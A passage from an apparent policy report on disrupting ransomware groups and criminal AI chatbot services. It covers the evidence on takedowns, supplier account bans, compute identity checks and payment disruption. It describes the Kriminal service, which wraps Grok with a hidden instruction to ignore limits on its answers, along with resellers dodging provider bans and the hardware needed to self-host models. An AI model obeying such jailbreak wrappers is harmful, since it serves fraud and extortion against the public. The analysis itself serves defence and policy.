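*Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, a report by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues from RUSI and the research group Virtual Routes, proposes judging an operation by its severity, its scope, how long the damage lasts and whether the group can reverse it, and the signal it sends to others. It warns against mistaking publicity for impact. By these measures, the Hive operation did more lasting damage to its target, while the LockBit operation sent the stronger signal.

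Meurs and colleagues studied 12,250 victims that 134 groups had named on leak sites up to March 4, 2024. They found 17 cases in which police or others acted against a group that was still active. The actions included making arrests, imposing sanctions, freezing cryptocurrency, releasing decryption tools and seizing leak sites. The group stopped in seven cases, continued in eight and took a new name in two.

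Seizing a group's leak site seems to have helped. Five groups stopped in the eight cases that included a seizure, compared with two in the nine cases that did not. However, nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts the researchers interviewed expected such seizures to be mainly symbolic.

But 17 cases are very few, and some of the seven groups might have stopped without police action. The researchers cite an average life of 70 days for ransomware brands in 2022. The data end two weeks after the LockBit takedown, so LockBit counts as one of the eight that continued. An analysis a year later might have described it quite differently.

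Meurs and colleagues also report little displacement, but they looked for groups that changed their names or their choice of victims. An affiliate who left LockBit for another group would not show up in their results.

### More attacks, fewer payments

Attacks appear to have kept rising. Check Point Research counted 977 victims on leak sites in the first quarter of 2024, when police took over LockBit, and 2,122 in the first quarter of 2026. The third quarter of 2026 set a record with 2,830, according to *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026).

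These counts are uncertain. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 6,256 victims for the first half of 2026, while Check Point's two quarterly totals add up to 4,261. In Google's report *Ransomware Under Pressure*, Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues (2026) warn that some groups invent victims or repost old ones.

A bigger problem is that groups mostly name the victims who refuse to pay. If they attack 1,000 companies and 64% pay, about 360 names can appear on leak sites. If only 29% pay, about 710 can appear from the same number of attacks. Part of the recent rise in listed victims may therefore be due to extortion failing more often.

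Those two percentages are the payment rates that Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency tracing company, reported for 2024 and 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), by Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, also reports that the share of Coveware's clients who paid fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026. Among clients threatened only with the publication of stolen data, 15% paid.

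The total amount paid has fallen less steadily. FinCEN recorded $734 million in payments in 2024, a third less than in 2023, although the number of incidents fell by only 2%. Chainalysis traced about $820 million for 2025, compared with $892 million for 2024, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. But Chainalysis's first estimate for 2024 was only $813 million, and it expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments, so the apparent drop may disappear.

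Large payments from a few rich victims can also hide the trend. The average payment recorded by Coveware nearly tripled in the second quarter of 2026, to $1.88 million, largely because a group called Silent Ransom extorted large sums from law firms. The median payment halved to $150,000.

### Why victims stopped paying

FinCEN notes that payments fell in 2024 after police disrupted LockBit and another group, ALPHV. The two had taken about 30% of the ransom money FinCEN recorded between 2022 and 2024, so disrupting them plausibly mattered. But victims were also getting better at recovering on their own. The table shows Chainalysis's payment rates alongside figures that Sadayappan and colleagues quote from Unit 42, the threat intelligence and incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

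| Year | Victims who paid | Victims who restored files from backups |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 79% | 11% |
| 2023 | 72% | about 28% |
| 2024 | 64% | nearly half |

Backups began improving before the LockBit and ALPHV operations, and the steepest fall in payments, to 29%, came long after them, in 2025. Many insurers had also started requiring backups and stronger login checks before covering a company. Sadayappan and colleagues list better security, easier recovery and police pressure as likely reasons for shrinking profits.

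Police also influenced victims' decisions about whether to pay. When they searched LockBit's servers, they found stolen data that victims had paid the group to delete. Many lawyers and incident responders had advised paying because they assumed that LockBit had a financial reason to keep its word, and Coveware now treats that advice as mistaken. In another case, someone reportedly paid a group called Icarus to delete data stolen in June 2026 from Klue, a software company, but a second group turned out to have kept samples.

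A victim who refuses to pay today may have good backups, be following an insurer's advice and remember that LockBit lied. Police deserve part of the credit for the decline in payments, but no published figure separates the causes.

### The case that affiliates only scatter

Sceptics point out that police usually target a group's servers and leaders, while the affiliates who break into companies stay free. Check Point's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025* (2025) argues that affiliates quickly join or start other groups, so a takedown removes a brand but reduces attacks only briefly. It counted a stable 520 to 540 victims a month despite many takedowns.

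The Gentlemen, a newer group, fits this account well. Its founder worked with LockBit, Medusa and Embargo, then joined Qilin, which he left over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. He started with access to about 14,700 hacked network devices. His group went from no victims in August 2025 to 166 in the first quarter of 2026, more than LockBit.

Disruption can also provoke worse attacks. After the FBI seized ALPHV's site in December 2023, the group lifted its ban on attacking hospitals. Two months later an affiliate crippled Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments across the United States. ALPHV's developers took the $22 million ransom, cheated the affiliate out of his share and disappeared. The stolen data then turned up with another group, RansomHub.

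Even so, moving is risky because a new partner may be a thief or a police informant, and Sadayappan and colleagues see signs that groups now vet affiliates more strictly. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* finds growing paranoia among Russian-speaking operators, though it attributes this to pressure from the Russian state as well as mistrust. Paul Foster of the NCA told Computer Weekly that ransomware had "plateaued, but not decreased", though later counts make a plateau harder to defend. He considered a plateau a success because attacks had been accelerating before the LockBit operation.

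Arresting affiliates would answer the sceptics more directly, and some live where police can arrest them. *The Ransomware Task Force report five years later* (solomonh) describes two American cybersecurity professionals who each received four years in prison for ALPHV attacks. In November 2026, police in Ukraine and the FBI arrested four members of a gang that had extorted $40.5 million from at least 28 companies, according to *Ukraine arrests key members of ransomware gang that extorted $40.5 million* (Markovic, 2026). It is too early to know what effect those arrests had.

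### What would work against a criminal AI service

Fear of exposure should carry over best to criminal AI services. Police who seized a criminal chatbot could, with little extra effort, greet its customers by username, as the NCA greeted LockBit's affiliates. Any saved prompts might include the name of a company that a customer planned to attack. Customers who used nicknames and paid in cryptocurrency would still be hard to identify, but they couldn't be sure they had never made a mistake that revealed who they were.

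A careful operator would avoid storing prompts, or at least promise not to, but customers would have no way to check. If police found saved prompts on the operator's server and said so publicly, customers of similar services would have reason to doubt the same promise, just as LockBit's victims learned to doubt that it deleted their data.

Damaging a chatbot seller's reputation would probably achieve less than damaging LockBit's. LockBit needed a good reputation because victims sent it hundreds of thousands of dollars on trust. A chatbot customer risks about $55 and can see within minutes whether the product works. Sellers kept using the WormGPT name even after the original's customers complained of being cheated. Buyers of expensive private installations rely more on trust, so exposure could hurt those sales more.

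Ransomware victims with good backups can refuse to pay, which leaves the group with nothing from the attack. Victims have no equivalent power over an AI seller, who collects a subscription fee whether or not the customer's phishing email fools anyone. Better defences could reduce the seller's income only slowly, if customers found that their attacks no longer made money and cancelled.

Police would also find no decryption keys on a service running a criminally hosted AI model. The closest substitute would be to watch the service secretly, warn the companies named in its customers' prompts and pass the malware it generated to antivirus firms. This could prevent real harm, but only when a prompt identified the target or the customer used the code unchanged. The FBI's help to Hive's victims was much more certain, because each key unlocked a particular victim's files.

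The AI seller also depends less on skilled partners. LockBit's affiliates were the people who broke into companies, and it lost nearly two-thirds of them. A chatbot seller who lost the same share of subscribers would lose income, but the model would work as well as before, and beginners could replace the subscribers who left.

AI could also make ransomware groups less dependent on partners. Sadayappan and colleagues report that some groups already offer affiliates AI tools for negotiating with victims or finding the most damaging stolen data. "Lone wolf" attackers were the largest category in Coveware's cases from the second quarter of 2026, at 17%. Coveware doesn't attribute this to AI. But if a single attacker can use a model for work that once required a developer or an affiliate, police will have fewer partnerships to break up.

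## Cutting off cloud, model and computing suppliers

ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, concludes in *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* that Kriminal, a criminal AI service that anyone can find through Google, owns almost nothing it sells. Kriminal advertises itself as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", but in August 2026 ThreatDown's researchers found a list of suppliers in the code that Kriminal's website sends to visitors' browsers. For each supplier, the list included a link to the page where Kriminal's operators top up their credit.

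Subscriptions range from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800, and there is a limited free version. Customers can also buy dossiers compiled from public sources for 55 to 90 cents each, or pay 12 cents to trace cryptocurrency transactions. The table lists the main suppliers and what each can probably see.

| Supplier | What Kriminal gets from it | What the supplier can see |
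|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok, the main model, sold on at 10 cents a message | Every request to Grok, including Kriminal's hidden instruction |
| Anthropic | Claude, for long documents, at 15 cents a message | Requests to Claude, perhaps through a middleman |
| OpenRouter | Access to the models Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 | Requests to those models |
| Tavily | Web searches | Search terms |
| Google Cloud | Website hosting | The customer account and the site it runs |
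| Cloudflare | Delivery of the site to visitors | Traffic |
| NowPayments | Cryptocurrency checkout | Payments, but not what they bought |

The evidence for Grok is stronger than the evidence for Claude. When the researchers asked the chatbot which model it was, it answered Grok 4, made by xAI. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) points out that Claude appears only in the code, which doesn't show how Kriminal obtained access. The chatbot's answer and the code both indicate xAI, but they differ on the version, since the code lists only Grok 3 models. Those date from early 2025, so ThreatDown's description of the product as frontier AI for $12.99 is somewhat overstated.

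Kriminal claims on its homepage to have more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. If every message had cost 10 cents, the total would be $1,840. Kriminal may have invented these figures, but even the business it advertises is small.

### The supplier that sees the most

ThreatDown argues that this arrangement makes Kriminal resilient. Each supplier sees only its own part, so closing the service would take about a dozen separate abuse reports, and there is no bulletproof host to seize.

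xAI can do more than Cloudflare or NowPayments. Every request from Kriminal includes a statement that the model is KRIMINAL and should ignore any instructions that limit its answers, so xAI can recognise the misuse without knowing who hosts the website or how customers pay. xAI can also close the account on its own.

Kriminal would also find xAI harder to replace than a web host. DDoS-for-hire sites that lost their domains were often back within a day. Kriminal could move its customers to Mistral Large or Llama 3.3, whose weights are public, but those models are older and customers might notice the change.

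xAI doesn't have to prove a crime before it acts. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) notes that Grok's acceptable use policy, updated five days before the research came out, bans both jailbreaking and reselling the model's answers. On the day of publication, xAI had not said publicly whether it had closed the accounts.

### How providers find the accounts

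Google disabled all the accounts and projects it had linked to Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private, self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, found that the service actually ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini. Xanthorox would have lost every model it used only if the other suppliers had done the same.

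Providers can find a wrapper most quickly by searching incoming requests for its hidden instruction. The operator can rewrite that instruction in a few minutes, so providers also look for habits that are harder to change.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company linked accounts in a different kind of case: distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It linked accounts by their internet addresses and the technical data attached to each request. In DeepSeek's case, accounts also shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent coordinated requests.

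A wrapper is probably harder to spot than distillation. The distillation requests came in huge numbers and repeatedly targeted the same narrow skills, while the customers of a criminal chatbot ask about many things. A lawful customer-service chatbot, like a criminal one, sends one fixed instruction followed by questions from hundreds of strangers. The provider therefore has to look at what people are asking, and a mistake can shut down an honest company's product.

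Providers can help one another by sharing what they find. Anthropic says it passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and that partners who had seen the same behaviour on their own systems confirmed some of its conclusions. If xAI found the payment card or server address behind Kriminal's account, OpenRouter and Anthropic could search for the same details. They could do this without exchanging customers' conversations, which would be much more intrusive.

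Reports from outsiders get mixed results. In July 2026 the identity company Okta told Cloudflare about Poison Claude, a service that resold access to Claude at a steep discount. According to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main site but declined to act on a second domain the service used. A useful report to xAI about Kriminal would include the text of the hidden instruction, because xAI could search its own records for it, while Cloudflare has no equivalent record to check.

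### How operators come back

A banned operator can open another account, and software makes this easy to repeat. Anthropic found one network of resellers running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, some with Anthropic and some with cloud companies that offer Claude. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. The network also mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made them harder to detect.

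Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes hackers linked to China testing a program that signs up for premium AI accounts and then cancels them. The program is supposed to handle the puzzles and text-message codes meant to stop automated sign-ups. Another group pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Both used publicly available software, so the operator of a criminal chatbot could do the same. Google suggests identifying the servers that these pooling services use, which could expose many accounts at once.

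Poison Claude shows how the business makes money. Amazon gives new cloud customers $100 in credit, which they can spend on AI models including Claude. The operators said they collected accounts with this credit and sold the use of the credit at 5% to 15% of the official price, so $100 of credit brings in only $5 to $15. Amazon offered a further $100 to customers who completed certain tasks, which would raise the maximum to $30 per account.

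These margins are thin enough that providers could make the fraud unprofitable. The seller would lose money on any fake account that cost him more than $30 to set up. A provider could raise his costs by checking identity before granting free credit, or by releasing the credit in small amounts as an account builds a normal history. Okta recommends requiring passkeys (logins tied to a particular device) and says it has not yet seen passkeys used in the sign-up fraud it tracks. Okta sells this kind of login technology, but its argument about cost is sound.

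A configuration mistake revealed that Poison Claude had 881 users. Many people use resellers like it because they want a discount or live in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude, and Okta doesn't describe them all as criminals. But a reseller also hides the operator of a wrapper, because Anthropic sees the reseller's accounts instead of his. If Anthropic bans one, the reseller can move him to another. He would still need a jailbreak, because buying Claude through a reseller doesn't remove its safeguards.

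Criminals are harder to detect when they use stolen API keys, because the account belongs to an honest customer with a record of normal use. Microsoft alleged this method in the Storm-2139 case. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that criminals break into poorly secured AI software to collect keys and sell them on a thriving black market.

Closing the account would punish the victim, so the provider has to notice the theft and replace the key, which can take a while. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who used one company's stolen key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain and probe another company's systems. Okta suggests replacing permanent keys with ones that expire quickly. A thief who copied a key valid for an hour would soon need another, but he could get one if he still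 had access to the victim's computers.

### How much hardware a model needs

The operator of a self-hosted service has no account with a model provider to lose, but he does need hardware. Large models usually run on specialised processors called GPUs, and a common data-centre type has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The memory needed for the weights depends on how many parameters the model has and how many bits the computer uses to store each one:

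memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. Compressing them to 4 bits cuts memory use to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality.

| Model | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB processors needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.9 billion parameters | 42 GB | 10 GB | One, or a good home computer |
| 120 billion parameters | 240 GB | 60 GB | One |
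| 753 billion parameters (GLM-5.3) | 1,506 GB | 377 GB | Five |

The real figures are a little higher, because some parts of a model are usually stored with more bits per parameter and each conversation also takes up memory. OpenAI reports that the larger of its two gpt-oss open-weight models has 116.8 billion parameters and a file of about 65 GB, which fits on one 80 GB processor. The smaller model has 20.9 billion parameters and runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

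Z.ai's model page lists GLM-5.3 at 753 billion parameters, but some sources give 744 billion. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* explains that Z.ai advertised 744 billion for this family of models, while the published files for GLM-5.2, which has the same base, contain just over 753 billion. The right number here is 753 billion because an operator has to load the files, though he needs five processors at either size.

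The cost of renting processors is manageable. Anthropic's researchers paid about $2 an hour per processor when they removed GLM-5.3's refusals. At that price, one processor costs about $1,460 a month, and a server with eight, a common size, costs about $11,700. The hypothetical service with 300 subscribers, which takes in $16,500 a month, could easily afford to run a 120-billion-parameter model, but running GLM-5.3 on an eight-processor server would take about 70% of its revenue.

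The operator of a small service may not need to rent computing power. LM Studio's *gpt-oss-120b*, a page by the maker of software for running models at home, lists 65 GB of ordinary system memory as the minimum for OpenAI's larger model. The model uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each word or piece of a word it writes, so it can run without a data-centre processor, though it would be slow with many customers. If Luciferus really has 120 billion parameters, its seller could be running it on a computer at home.

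Restricting processor rental is a poor way to control small and medium-sized models. It works somewhat better for the largest models, which matter most for serious hacking, but universities and start-ups also commonly buy eight-processor servers. Cloud companies normally see a customer's usage and monthly bill but do not read the prompts.

If the operator pays another company to run the open-weight model for him, as Kriminal does with Llama 3.3, that company can cut him off just as xAI can. Many operators may choose this anyway, because paying per message is cheaper than keeping a server running when few customers are using it.

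### Checking who rents the processors

Banks must verify their customers' identities, and several proposals would extend this duty to companies that rent out computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require these checks for the largest AI projects. The government would set the threshold of computing power at which the checks apply and adjust it over time. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would also develop the expertise to run the scheme and encourage other countries to adopt it.

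The proposed thresholds are meant to cover developers of the most advanced models and exempt everyone else. Training such a model takes thousands of processors. A criminal running GLM-5.3 on five or eight would be far below any such threshold, and lowering it enough to include him would also cover many small companies and research groups.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a broader rule on January 29, 2024. The bureau's head said it would put foreign hackers "on notice". Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report customers who used their machines to train large AI models. The department could restrict customers from particular countries and exempt some providers.

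This would suit criminal hosting better, because the identity checks don't depend on training a huge model. Including resellers also matters, because bulletproof hosts such as MaxiDed hid behind them. But as far as the public record shows, the rule has never been finalized or taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

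The proposed rule has also lost part of its legal basis. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence*, it carried out a 2021 presidential order on cyberattacks and parts of President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. The 2021 order, which Trump had signed, dealt with foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, so a future rule on identity checks could still rest on it.

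A different American rule did take effect, on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the purpose is to stop customers getting around chip export limits by renting the chips in another country.

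The new rule may encourage data centres to ask more about who owns their customers. It would do little about a criminal in Romania or Brazil who rents one server, or a Russian who poses as a small Dutch company and uses too little computing to count as significant.

### Objections to identity checks

Collecting identity documents creates a risk for everyone who hands them over. According to Okta, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new customers for a government-issued ID and a live selfie. If every small hosting company had to do the same, thousands of firms would hold copies of passports, and some would lose them to hackers. Journalists and dissidents may also have good reason not to give a hosting company their names.

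The cost of checks would fall unevenly. A $5 check would be trivial for a customer renting an eight-processor server for $11,700 a month, but a large expense for a host whose customers pay $10. Governments could limit the burden by requiring checks only for rentals of advanced processors, though this would miss wrappers and services running smaller models.

Foreign providers are the most serious difficulty. A US rule can reach American cloud companies and their resellers, but an independent host in a country with no such rule could advertise that it does no checks, much as bulletproof hosts already advertise that they ignore complaints. Honest customers who dislike the paperwork might move there too, so American companies would lose business and criminals would have more lawful traffic to hide among.

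Criminals can also give false names, as the VPN operator Dmytro Rashevskyi allegedly did, or pay someone to rent a machine for them. Checks would still make this slower and more expensive, and a false identity leaves evidence, such as a photograph or a payment, that police can follow later.

Identity checks are most justified when a new account comes with something valuable, such as free AI credit or access to a powerful commercial model. Providers of these accounts can combine a customer's identity with the activity they observe. A company that only rents out processors learns just the customer's name, and may never have reason to suspect that the name is false.

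### Using other people's servers

An operator can avoid both the rent and the identity check by using someone else's computer without permission. Companies, universities and hobbyists run open-weight models on their own machines, and some leave them open to the internet without a password. Anyone who finds one can send it requests while the owner pays for the electricity. In more serious cases, criminals break into a company's cloud account and run their own software there. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that organisations with large cloud and AI resources are at particular risk of this.

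Criminals can also gain access to AI models by attacking the software that connects companies to them. In March 2026 a criminal group calling itself TeamPCP planted a password-stealing program in LiteLLM, a popular tool that lets one application use models from several providers. According to Google's May report, the theft could have exposed many companies' AI keys. The group also stole cloud passwords and made money from them by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs.

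Hijacked servers have drawbacks for someone selling a monthly subscription. The owner may switch the machine off or notice a bill several times the usual size. An open server also runs whatever model its owner chose, often a small one that still refuses harmful requests. An operator could spread customers over many such machines, as resellers do with accounts, but the service would be less predictable than on a rented server.

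Seizing a hijacked computer would harm its owner, who is a victim. Police and security companies can do more good by finding exposed machines and warning the people responsible for them, as they do with computers infected by a botnet. The makers of model-hosting software could help by requiring a password before a server accepts requests from the internet. Cloud companies could limit how much a new or long-inactive account can spend on processors without human approval. This would make a stolen account less useful and protect its owner from a large bill.

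## Cutting off payments

An operator who runs a service on stolen accounts or hijacked servers may pay suppliers nothing, but still has to collect money from customers. Researchers first measured the effect of blocking customer payments by studying sellers of unlicensed drugs and pirated software, who depended on credit cards. Criminal AI services often take cryptocurrency instead, and some companies that handle it don't ask who their clients are.

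### How a payment reaches the operator

Suppose a customer pays $55 by card for a month's access. The seller's website sends the card number to the acquiring bank, which collects the seller's money. That bank asks the customer's bank to approve the charge through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard. If the customer's bank agrees, the money usually moves about a day later. Some sellers can't get an account of their own, so they use a payment service provider, which collects card payments for many merchants.

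A customer who pays in cryptocurrency buys coins on an exchange and sends them to an address shown at the checkout. A checkout processor may create that address and forward the coins to the operator. The operator then sells them on an exchange for ordinary money. Many criminals prefer stablecoins, tokens whose issuer promises to keep their value fixed, usually at one dollar.

| Route | Who handles the payment | How they can stop it |
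|---|---|---|
| Card | Customer's bank | Refuse the charge |
| Card | Card network | Fine the acquiring bank or expel it |
| Card | Acquiring bank or payment service provider | Close the seller's account and keep money in reserve |
| Cryptocurrency | Exchange where the customer buys coins | Block transfers to a known criminal address |
| Cryptocurrency | Stablecoin issuer | Freeze the coins at an address (Bitcoin has no issuer) |
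| Cryptocurrency | Checkout processor | Close the operator's account |
| Cryptocurrency | Exchange where the operator sells coins | Freeze his balance and identify him to police |

A card payment has to pass through every company on its route, but cryptocurrency users can avoid most of the companies that might handle theirs. A customer who already owns coins doesn't need an exchange, and an operator can post a wallet address on Telegram instead of hiring a payment processor. Exchanges are harder for the operator to avoid when turning coins into cash, though he can sell them privately or spend them directly with a bulletproof host.

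### Three banks behind most of the spam

In 2011 a group of American researchers traced payments for goods advertised in spam emails. They bought goods from the advertised websites and worked with their card issuer to see which banks received the money. Only 13 banks handled the 76 purchases that went through. Three of those banks handled payments for the sites advertised in more than 95% of the spam.

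Several of the researchers then tested whether closing the accounts would work. As McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain in *Priceless*, a seller could replace a lost domain name within minutes for a few dollars, but establishing a new banking relationship could take weeks. Banks commonly withheld 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days in case customers disputed their charges. A large seller who lost an account could forfeit more than $1 million.

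Companies whose products were being copied had begun trying to cut off the sellers' payments. They placed undercover orders to identify a seller's acquiring bank, then complained to the card network, which could fine the bank if it kept the seller as a customer. Over two years, McCoy and colleagues attempted 676 orders from 40 sales networks, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling software. The 429 successful orders went through 30 banks. The researchers looked at what happened to each network's next order after one of its merchant accounts fell out of use, and whether anyone was known to have complained about that account.

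| Next order | Software, after a complaint | Software, no complaint | Drugs, after a complaint | Drugs, no complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 2 (13%) | 18 (41%) | 3 (9%) | 49 (35%) |
| Went through a different bank | 8 (50%) | 18 (41%) | 25 (78%) | 66 (47%) |
| No further order succeeded | 6 (38%) | 8 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 26 (18%) |

Complaints drove the drug sellers to new banks, which was expensive, but did not make them more likely to stop taking orders. The software sellers were about twice as likely to stop after a complaint. That comparison rests on only 16 accounts, but messages from the sellers support it. In November 2011, one network told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that the network was closing while it looked for another.

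McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. A large software maker had pursued every network selling pirated programs and complained again whenever one found a new bank. Two networks kept their accounts by removing that company's products from sale. The other software makers could have complained too but had not organised to do so.

The drug sellers found other ways to hide. In 2010 about 90% of their card transactions carried the correct category code. By the last two months of the study, nearly 70% carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. Some sellers demanded photo ID to keep out undercover buyers, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were now completed. In a later talk, McCoy (2016) described illicit payment processors sharing blacklists of suspected investigators. The sellers therefore lost real customers by hiding from investigators,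 and some of the failed orders in the study may have been refusals to serve the researchers.

### PayPal and the DDoS-for-hire sites

Payment firms have also acted against DDoS-for-hire sites, whose cheap subscriptions are closer to what AI services sell. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) followed 23 stable sites that took PayPal. After observing them for about six weeks in 2014, the researchers began reporting the sites' accounts to PayPal, which investigated the accounts and froze the money in them.

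Before the reports, 70% to 80% of the sites could take PayPal on a given day. That share fell to about half within a day or two and later fluctuated between 10% and 30%. The average life of an account fell from about eight days to a little over three. Seven of the sites closed, and some owners blamed the money they had lost in frozen accounts. Other owners disguised the link between their website and PayPal, or made customers open a support ticket to get payment details.

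The study has no comparison group, so some of the seven might have closed anyway. But many owners kept opening new PayPal accounts even though they risked losing the balance each time, which suggests the alternatives brought in much less money.

The leaked database of vDOS, probably the most successful booter when it was hacked, confirms this. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, uses the database to study two years in which the site earned more than $597,000 and launched 915,000 attacks. According to KrebsOnSecurity's (2017) summary of the study, monthly revenue peaked at more than $42,000 just before PayPal began closing the accounts and had fallen to just over $20,000 by the last full month on record.

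vDOS's income fell slowly. By August 2015 its monthly PayPal income was down $12,458, or 44%, from the average of the previous five months. Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, or 71%, which replaced about half of the loss, so combined income from the two channels fell by only about 16%. In September vDOS took $18,167 through other card processors, which then closed its accounts one after another. By June 2016 income through these processors had fallen to $1,700, and in July customers could pay only in Bitcoin.

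Monthly attacks also fell by about 40%, from just under 100,000 to just under 60,000. The attack records are incomplete, and one site's decline could have had other causes. The owners may also have lost less than the fall in revenue, because PayPal could freeze money customers had already paid, which nobody could do with Bitcoin.

*Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017), a companion study of the same database, found that customers who had paid by PayPal or similar methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin, so much of the extra Bitcoin income probably came from new customers.

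Buyers on a hacking forum such as Exploit are less likely to be put off by having to pay in cryptocurrency, since many already own it. *Stress Testing the Booters* warns that payments between criminals are harder to disrupt than payments from ordinary consumers. The card networks have already had their full effect on many AI services. A curious beginner who has only a bank card must learn to buy cryptocurrency before paying Kriminal. Payment firms can preserve that obstacle by closing any card account such a seller opens.

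### Checkouts without identity checks

Kriminal's checkout processor, NowPayments, requires no identity check, according to ThreatDown. The payment record doesn't show what the customer bought, but an investigator could document this in a complaint by buying the $12.99 plan, saving the checkout page and sending the processor the transaction details. The software makers used this method, which is easier with most cryptocurrencies because their transactions are public and can be traced without a bank's help.

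Losing the processor would hurt Kriminal much less than losing a bank hurt the software sellers. Banks kept a reserve because customers could reverse card payments months later. Cryptocurrency payments are final, so a processor has no similar reason to hold back 10% of sales, and the operator has little to forfeit. He could move to another processor the same day. The first processor would also have little to give the police if it never learned his name.

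Governments can act against the processor itself if it knowingly serves criminals. In September 2024 the US sanctioned an exchange called Cryptex and Sergey Ivanov, a Russian it accused of handling payments for criminal markets and ransomware groups for about 20 years. Sanctions are a poor fit for a processor with mostly lawful clients. Regulators would do better to require it to identify merchants, as banks must, but it could move to a country without such a rule.

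### Garantex and its successor

Exchanges matter more than checkouts because an operator usually needs an exchange to get ordinary money. Ransomware groups, among others, turned cryptocurrency into cash through Garantex, a popular Russian exchange. The US sanctioned Garantex in April 2022, but it stayed open for almost three more years. American prosecutors say it changed its cryptocurrency addresses daily so that US exchanges would not recognise and block them. They estimate that it had handled at least $96 billion in transactions since April 2019.

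Garantex closed only when enforcers combined several measures. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized its domains and servers, and Indian police arrested one of its alleged administrators within days. Tether, which issues the most widely used stablecoin, also froze about $28 million in Garantex's wallets. It could do this because its software blocks transfers from any address on its blocklist. The frozen money was only about 0.03% of what had passed through Garantex since 2019, but it belonged to current customers, and the exchange suspended trading.

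According to the US Treasury, Garantex's staff had created a new exchange, Grinex, and moved customers' deposits there. Customers recovered money in A7A5, a rouble-linked token that Tether cannot freeze. When the US sanctioned Grinex as well, in August 2025, Treasury said the exchange had already handled billions of dollars in transactions. The business clearly continued under its new name, though nobody has published a count of how many customers moved.

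A small AI service could avoid sanctions by cashing out through a private trader. The hypothetical seller with 300 subscribers needs to cash out at most $16,500 a month, which such a trader could handle. Sanctions work better on a careless seller who uses a large Western exchange, which knows his name and can answer a police request. Coinbase's part in the EvilTokens investigation shows that some exchanges will also look for criminals themselves.

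### Huione

Huione, a Cambodian financial group, ran a marketplace on Telegram where vendors sold money laundering services, stolen data and equipment for online fraud. The marketplace held buyers' payments, mostly in Tether's stablecoin, until vendors delivered. Elliptic, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, estimated the marketplace's total transactions at about $27 billion.

On May 1, 2025, the US Treasury's FinCEN proposed cutting Huione off from American banks. It accused the group of laundering at least $4 billion since August 2021. Two weeks later, Telegram banned thousands of accounts linked to Huione's marketplace, which announced it was closing.

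Vendors moved to Tudou Guarantee, a similar marketplace in which Huione owned a stake. Elliptic found that by late June, Tudou was handling nearly as much money each day as Huione's marketplace had before the ban. FinCEN did not finalise its own measure until October, so Telegram's ban did the immediate damage. The move to Tudou reversed most of that damage in about six weeks, roughly as long as DDoS attacks took to recover after the seizures of December 2022.

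Tether could in principle have frozen the coins held by either marketplace. Freezes suit a large pool of money that belongs to one organisation, but they work poorly against someone who receives $55 at a time and can convert it within the hour, before an investigator has finished tracing the payment.

### Civitai loses its card processor

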